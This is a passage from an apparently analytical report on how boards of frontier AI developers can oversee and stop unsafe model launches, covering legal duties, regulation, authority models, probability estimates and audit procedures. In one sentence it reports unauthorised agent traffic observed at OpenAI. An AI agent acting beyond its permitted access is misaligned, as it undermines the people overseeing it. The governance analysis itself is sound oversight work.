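The balancing duty in a public benefit corporation, such as Larkmoor or Anthropic, gives directors some protection when they delay a launch. They may weigh public safety against lost sales, even if a stockholder complains that the delay lost the company $70 million in sales.

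Under section 365 of the statute, the balancing requirement creates no duty to members of the public, even those who are injured. Only stockholders can sue to enforce it, and section 367 requires them to own together at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest who strike the balance badly haven't acted in bad faith for the purposes of an exculpation clause.

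Directors also owe the ordinary duty of oversight, and a stockholder doesn't need to hold 2 per cent of the shares to sue for a breach of it. An oversight claim over a dangerous launch may therefore be easier to bring than a claim about the public benefit, though it is no easier to win.

Nonprofit directors also owe fiduciary duties, but a nonprofit has no stockholders to enforce them. That role falls mainly to the state attorney general, who can take directors to court for neglecting the charity's purpose. The attorney general can act for the public without an ownership stake, but has many other charities to watch and may never learn about a particular launch.

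The OpenAI Foundation holds stock in OpenAI's operating company, so it could in principle bring an oversight suit against that company's directors. But directors who sit on both boards are unlikely to vote to sue themselves, so the company's other stockholders and the attorneys general are more plausible plaintiffs.

### What outside rules require of boards

California, New York and the European Union now regulate how AI developers govern themselves, but none of them requires a board to vote on releases.

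| Rule | Binding? | What it asks of internal governance | Board decision on release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | A published framework that covers governance and deployment decisions, and quarterly reports to directors on employees' safety disclosures | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | A published framework, which the developer must follow | Not required |
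| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | On companies that sign it | Clear responsibility for overseeing severe risks, and a decision that the risks are acceptable before release | Not required; another body may decide |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | A board committee, among other measures | Not required |

**California.** SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Larkmoor loses $10 million for every day of delay, so its revenue is presumably above that threshold. Larkmoor's framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance that makes sure people follow these procedures. Larkmoor may give these decisions to the board, the chief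 executive or anyone else.

The act does require a large developer to let employees who work on severe risks report dangers anonymously. The developer must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. If a Larkmoor tester used this channel to report the 9 per cent failure rate, the directors would eventually have to receive the report, even if management had removed the figure from the package. But a quarter is much longer than the ten days before a launch, so a drafter should require the company to give directors any report about a pending release the same day.

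**New York and Illinois.** Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act relies on the developer's published framework, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious safety incidents. A company that may fall under Illinois's SB 315 should check whether the text names the board and, if so, whether it requires a vote or only oversight.

**The European Union.** Developers of the most capable models can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its severe risks are acceptable. In the terms used for Larkmoor, somebody has to approve each release, but the code doesn't require that to be the board. Signatories should also assign oversight of these risks to the board's supervisory side or to another suitable independent body. A safety committee like Larkmoor's would fit that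 description well.

Companies join the White House accord voluntarily and nobody can enforce it in court, so it can't oblige a board to decide anything. A committee set up to honour it could still have legal consequences in Delaware. Its minutes would be open to inspection under section 220, and its members would have to respond to the warnings they received, taking them to the full board if the company gave the committee no power over releases.

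## Testing whether a right gives real control

To find out whether the Larkmoor board's right would stop a dangerous launch, an assessor has to ask who knows enough to use it. The directors could read every package, record every vote and win every lawsuit, and still approve whatever the chief executive proposes.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". It models a principal and an agent, and gives a board and its management as one example. Management looks for projects and recommends one. The board can spend time learning about the projects itself or rely on the recommendation.

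An informed board picks the project it likes best, but an uninformed board accepts management's suggestion, because the suggestion has some value on average and a blind choice could be much worse. Management then has real authority, although the board could overrule it at any time.

If the board holds the formal right, its expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

Here B is what the board gains from its preferred project, E is the chance that the board becomes informed, and e is the chance that management does. α is the share of B that the board gets on average when management's preferred project goes ahead instead, so a high α means their interests largely agree. The last term, g(E), is the cost of the directors' time.

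Suppose E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.7. The board's preference decides 20 per cent of cases and management's decides 72 per cent. In the other 8 per cent, neither side knows enough and nothing goes ahead. Before deducting for directors' time, the board's payoff is 0.70B. If the directors worked harder and raised E to 0.5, it would rise to 0.82B. But managers who expect to be overruled have less reason to investigate, and if e fell to 0.6, the payoff would drop to 0.71B. Aghion and Tirole give this loss of initiative as a reason for a principal to delegate.

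Real authority can move to management without any change in the formal right. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who has too many decisions, or too little time for each, approves more of them without examining them. When several principals share the benefit, each may leave the reading to the others. They also remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. Larkmoor could make one committee member responsible for reviewing each major release, starting with the testers' early results.

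Giving the board a stronger right can even reduce what directors hear. If management's interests differ sharply from the board's, management may benefit from withholding information, because an informed board would overrule it more often. This is another reason to let directors speak to the testers directly.

The basic model assumes that management's favourite project never leaves the board worse off than doing nothing, so it fits dangerous releases imperfectly. Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption in a footnote. If one project would do harm, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent produces verifiable evidence that the proposed project isn't the harmful one. Directors who can't judge an AI model themselves can do the same, and requiring their approval makes this the normal procedure.

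### One unsafe launch under two rights

Suppose Larkmoor is about to launch a model that ought to be stopped. The inputs below are illustrative, and the calculation treats them as independent. Under a veto, someone must tell the committee about the launch (0.9), and the committee must meet in time (0.8), understand the danger (0.6) and vote to stop (0.5). Management must then obey (0.95). The chance that all five happen is

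0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21.

None of the inputs is terrible, but the veto fails about four times in five.

Now suppose the launch needs the committee's approval, silence means no release, and there is a 5 per cent chance that management bypasses the rule. Management has to ask for a vote, so notice is no longer a separate step. If the committee fails to meet, the launch stops anyway. The chance of a stop on the planned date is

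0.95 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.42.

Most of this improvement comes from the committee failing to meet. The committee refuses the launch about 23 per cent of the time, barely more than under the veto, and missed meetings account for the other 19 points. Those stops may be temporary. If the committee eventually meets and is no better at spotting the danger than before, the chance that it finally refuses the model is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 28.5 per cent. In the remaining cases, the missed meeting delays the launch by only a few days, though someone may find the fault in that time.

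The same absences also delay safe launches. If one in twenty of Larkmoor's six major releases a year is unsafe, the other 5.7 are safe, and absences will delay about 1.1 of them. At three days each, those delays cost around $32 million a year. At the final refusal rate, approval stops eight percentage points more of the unsafe launches than a veto does. If each unsafe launch would do $5 billion of harm, approval prevents an average of $120 million more harm a year than a veto, so it is worth the cost here. This comparison leaves out safe launches the committee refuses by mistake, which can happen under either right.

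### Which input to improve first

Raising one input at a time by 0.1 gives the following chances of stopping the unsafe launch. Obedience can rise by only 0.05.

| Change | Veto | Approval, on the planned date | Approval, once the committee has met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 41.8% | 28.5% |
| The committee is always told | 22.8% | 41.8% | 28.5% |
| It meets in time more often (0.9) | 23.1% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
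| It understands the danger more often (0.7) | 23.9% | 45.6% | 33.3% |
| It votes to stop more often (0.6) | 24.6% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Management always obeys | 21.6% | 44.0% | 30.0% |

Better attendance lowers the figure for approval on the planned date, because the committee will sometimes meet and approve a launch that would otherwise have been delayed. Larkmoor should still want better attendance, because it also prevents delays to safe launches.

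The willingness to vote no is the weakest input and has the largest effect, but it's hard to raise by spending money. Understanding is close behind, and Larkmoor can pay to improve it by hiring an adviser for the committee. On these figures, raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 under required approval would prevent about $71 million of harm a year, far more than an adviser is likely to cost. Obedience is already at 0.95, so there is little to gain from improving it, though reformers often start there because an executive defying a board makes the most alarming story. Obedience would be lower at a company where executives have already launched something without permission, and the priority might change.

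Treating the inputs as independent can overstate how many unsafe launches a veto stops. Suppose management is open about half of all launches and secretive about the rest. When it is open, the committee always hears of the launch and understands a danger 90 per cent of the time. When it is secretive, the committee hears of 80 per cent of launches and understands a danger 30 per cent of the time. The averages are still 0.9 and 0.6, but the veto now works 34 per cent of the time when management is open and 9 per cent when it is secretive. If management is secretive about four in five unsafe launches, the veto stops only 14 per cent of all unsafe launches.

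### What researchers know about AI companies' boards

Researchers have written more about what AI companies' boards should have than about how well those boards work. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts to rate 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 51 replied. A board risk committee and a chief risk officer each averaged 1.4, and an internal audit team averaged 1.3. An emergency plan, covering matters such as when to switch a system off, averaged 1.6.

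These are favourable ratings, but the average for all 50 practices was 1.39, so a board risk committee was about as popular as the average practice. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording encouraged agreement, and they didn't ask for reasons. The ratings also don't show whether experts who favour a risk committee want it to vote on releases. The survey dates from spring 2023, when the leading companies had apparently disclosed none of these three governance structures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since formed board committees on safety.

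*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of a separate oversight body into responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making (including whether its decisions bind the company) and resources. For an assessor, resources matter nearly as much as binding power, since members who can't afford expert help may make binding decisions that only repeat management's view.

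In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent overall and 20 per cent on risk governance, where a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 75 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and the median for an executive risk officer was also zero. They found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. But they scored only documents, so a company with a capable committee would do badly if its framework didn't mention it.

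It is hard to judge a board's expertise from the existence of a committee. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have given AI oversight to a specific committee, such as audit. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop frontier models, and an audit committee may have nobody who can interpret the results of a dangerous-capability test. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) sensibly recommends education programmes and directors with relevant expertise, but it doesn't establish how often expert directors stop a bad launch.

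*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that boards are needed because they are the only body that oversees senior management's decisions, and they have a longer time horizon than executives. It also argues for outside auditors, because internal ones may lack technical expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that auditors need deep knowledge of AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and warns against letting companies shop for favourable ones. A former employee may have this knowledge but still own shares in the company that are hard to sell while it is private.

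A director can count as independent and still have business ties to the company. Not For Private Gain notes that Altman was the only employee on OpenAI's board in September 2026, so most directors could count as independent. Yet two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, ran companies that were OpenAI customers. A customer may want a new model quickly. These ties don't prove that either man would vote badly, but an assessor should ask about directors' customer relationships and investments as well as their jobs.

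### An assessor's procedure

Outsiders usually see only what a company chooses to disclose, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. An assessor therefore needs a contract that gives access to original records and staff. The work could then go in this order:

1. Identify the right and its default from the current text, and collect earlier versions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.
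2. Choose three past releases: the most capable model, one to which a tester objected, and one that management exempted from a vote. The company shouldn't make the choice.
3. Reconstruct each timetable from emails and system logs, including when a tester first recorded a problem and when the directors heard of it.
4. Ask committee members separately what the main danger was and what result would have made them refuse.
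5. Observe a rehearsed stop.
6. Give every input a low and a high value, and calculate the result for both.

The last step is to use a range for each input, to avoid false precision. If the five veto inputs could be as low as 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, or as high as 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 1, the veto would stop between 6 and 50 per cent of unsafe launches. With a range that wide, an assessor needs better evidence before calling the right strong or weak.

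| Evidence to ask for | What to look for | Input it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes and the papers behind them | Who questioned the results, and whether the plan changed | Understanding and voting |
| Dates of packages | Days between delivery and launch, and how often directors gave up reading time | Notice and meeting in time |
| Refusals and conditions | Whether anyone checked a condition before launch, and who checked it | Voting and obedience |
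| Independent advice | Who chose and paid the adviser, and whether the advice arrived before the vote | Understanding |
| Technical means of stopping deployment | Who can switch access on or off, and whether a launch can proceed without a recorded vote | Obedience or bypass |
| A rehearsed stop | The date, the time taken, what failed and who watched | Meeting in time and obedience |

For missing items, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful standard. It asks companies for a named decision owner, a date, a measurable number, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has neither used nor tested a stop should say so. The proposal draws on older practices, such as bank supervision, and the paper acknowledges that the theories behind it don't prove it will work. Still, an assessor can check a rehearsal claim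 such as "the committee last rehearsed a stop on 4 May, and it took 31 hours", unlike a general assurance that "the committee has robust oversight".

Checking dates can reveal failures that board minutes don't show. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised agent traffic in May 2026, but the company didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording how long it takes to get from a warning sign to an adequate assessment. If Larkmoor takes two months to understand a warning, giving the board ten days' notice won't help much, because the package the board receives will leave out the danger.

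A committee's advisers should be independent in practice. At NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could kill astronauts. Larkmoor's committee could likewise choose its own adviser and pay them from a budget that the chief executive can't cut. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to disclose how much money, staff and access to technology its safety committee receives, in specific numbers that outsiders can track from year to year. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Bret Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so his answer doesn't settle whether the safety committee has help with oversight.

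A technical block makes the written right harder to ignore. Larkmoor could set up its release system so that engineers can't release a model until the company secretary enters the committee's vote. The assessor should try to launch a harmless test model without that entry. Someone must also hold emergency access for security fixes, and the log should record every use of it.

To rehearse a withdrawal, the committee's chair could order one at nine on a Saturday morning for a small service that few customers rely on. Larkmoor's charter allows 24 hours to end access. If the drill takes 31 hours, the same seven-hour overrun on the main model would add 875,000 user-days of exposure. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so for those releases the drill has to test whether the company can stop the upload.

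### Why an unused right proves little

Suppose Larkmoor's committee votes on 18 major releases in three years and never refuses one. If one in twenty releases is unsafe, a vigilant committee that refuses 80 per cent of unsafe releases and no safe ones would still have a 48 per cent chance of refusing none of the 18. A passive committee, which approves everything, would be certain to refuse none. An assessor who began with even odds between the two should now put the chance that the committee is passive at about 68 per cent, which is too low to settle the question.

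Even this is too strong a conclusion to draw from the record if executives drop weak proposals because they expect a refusal. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone counting how often a superior overrules subordinates must correct for such self-censorship. Frequent refusals are also ambiguous, because they may come from careful directors or from a company that keeps proposing unsafe models. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore give more weight to how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to order a stop. At Larkmoor, that count would include a launch that management limited to selected customers after a director's question.

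Ordinary boards don't often disagree with management either. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied board minutes in *What do Boards Really Do?* and found that directors disagreed with the chief executive 3.3 per cent of the time and asked for more information or an update on 8 per cent of issues. Management presented a single option on 99 per cent of issues. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at nine companies controlled by the Israeli government, according to NBER's *What Do Boards Really Do?*, so the rates may not apply to AI developers.

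At those rates, 18 votes have a 45 per cent chance of including at least one disagreement and a 78 per cent chance of including at least one request for information. Three years without a request for information is therefore a worse sign than three years without a disagreement. Larkmoor could also require every package to include an alternative, such as a limited release, so that directors can choose something other than yes or no.

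Directors who use a lesser power may not use a stronger one. Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The two formal delay requests in Kolter's testimony are only weak evidence that OpenAI's committee would refuse a release outright.

An assessor can test judgement more directly by giving the committee a realistic package with a serious fault planted in it. The directors should agree to such tests beforehand without knowing when they will happen, and the assessor must reveal the exercise before anyone acts on the vote. If the directors miss the fault, the problem is their understanding. If they find it and approve the launch anyway, more expert advice probably won't help, and Larkmoor may need different directors.
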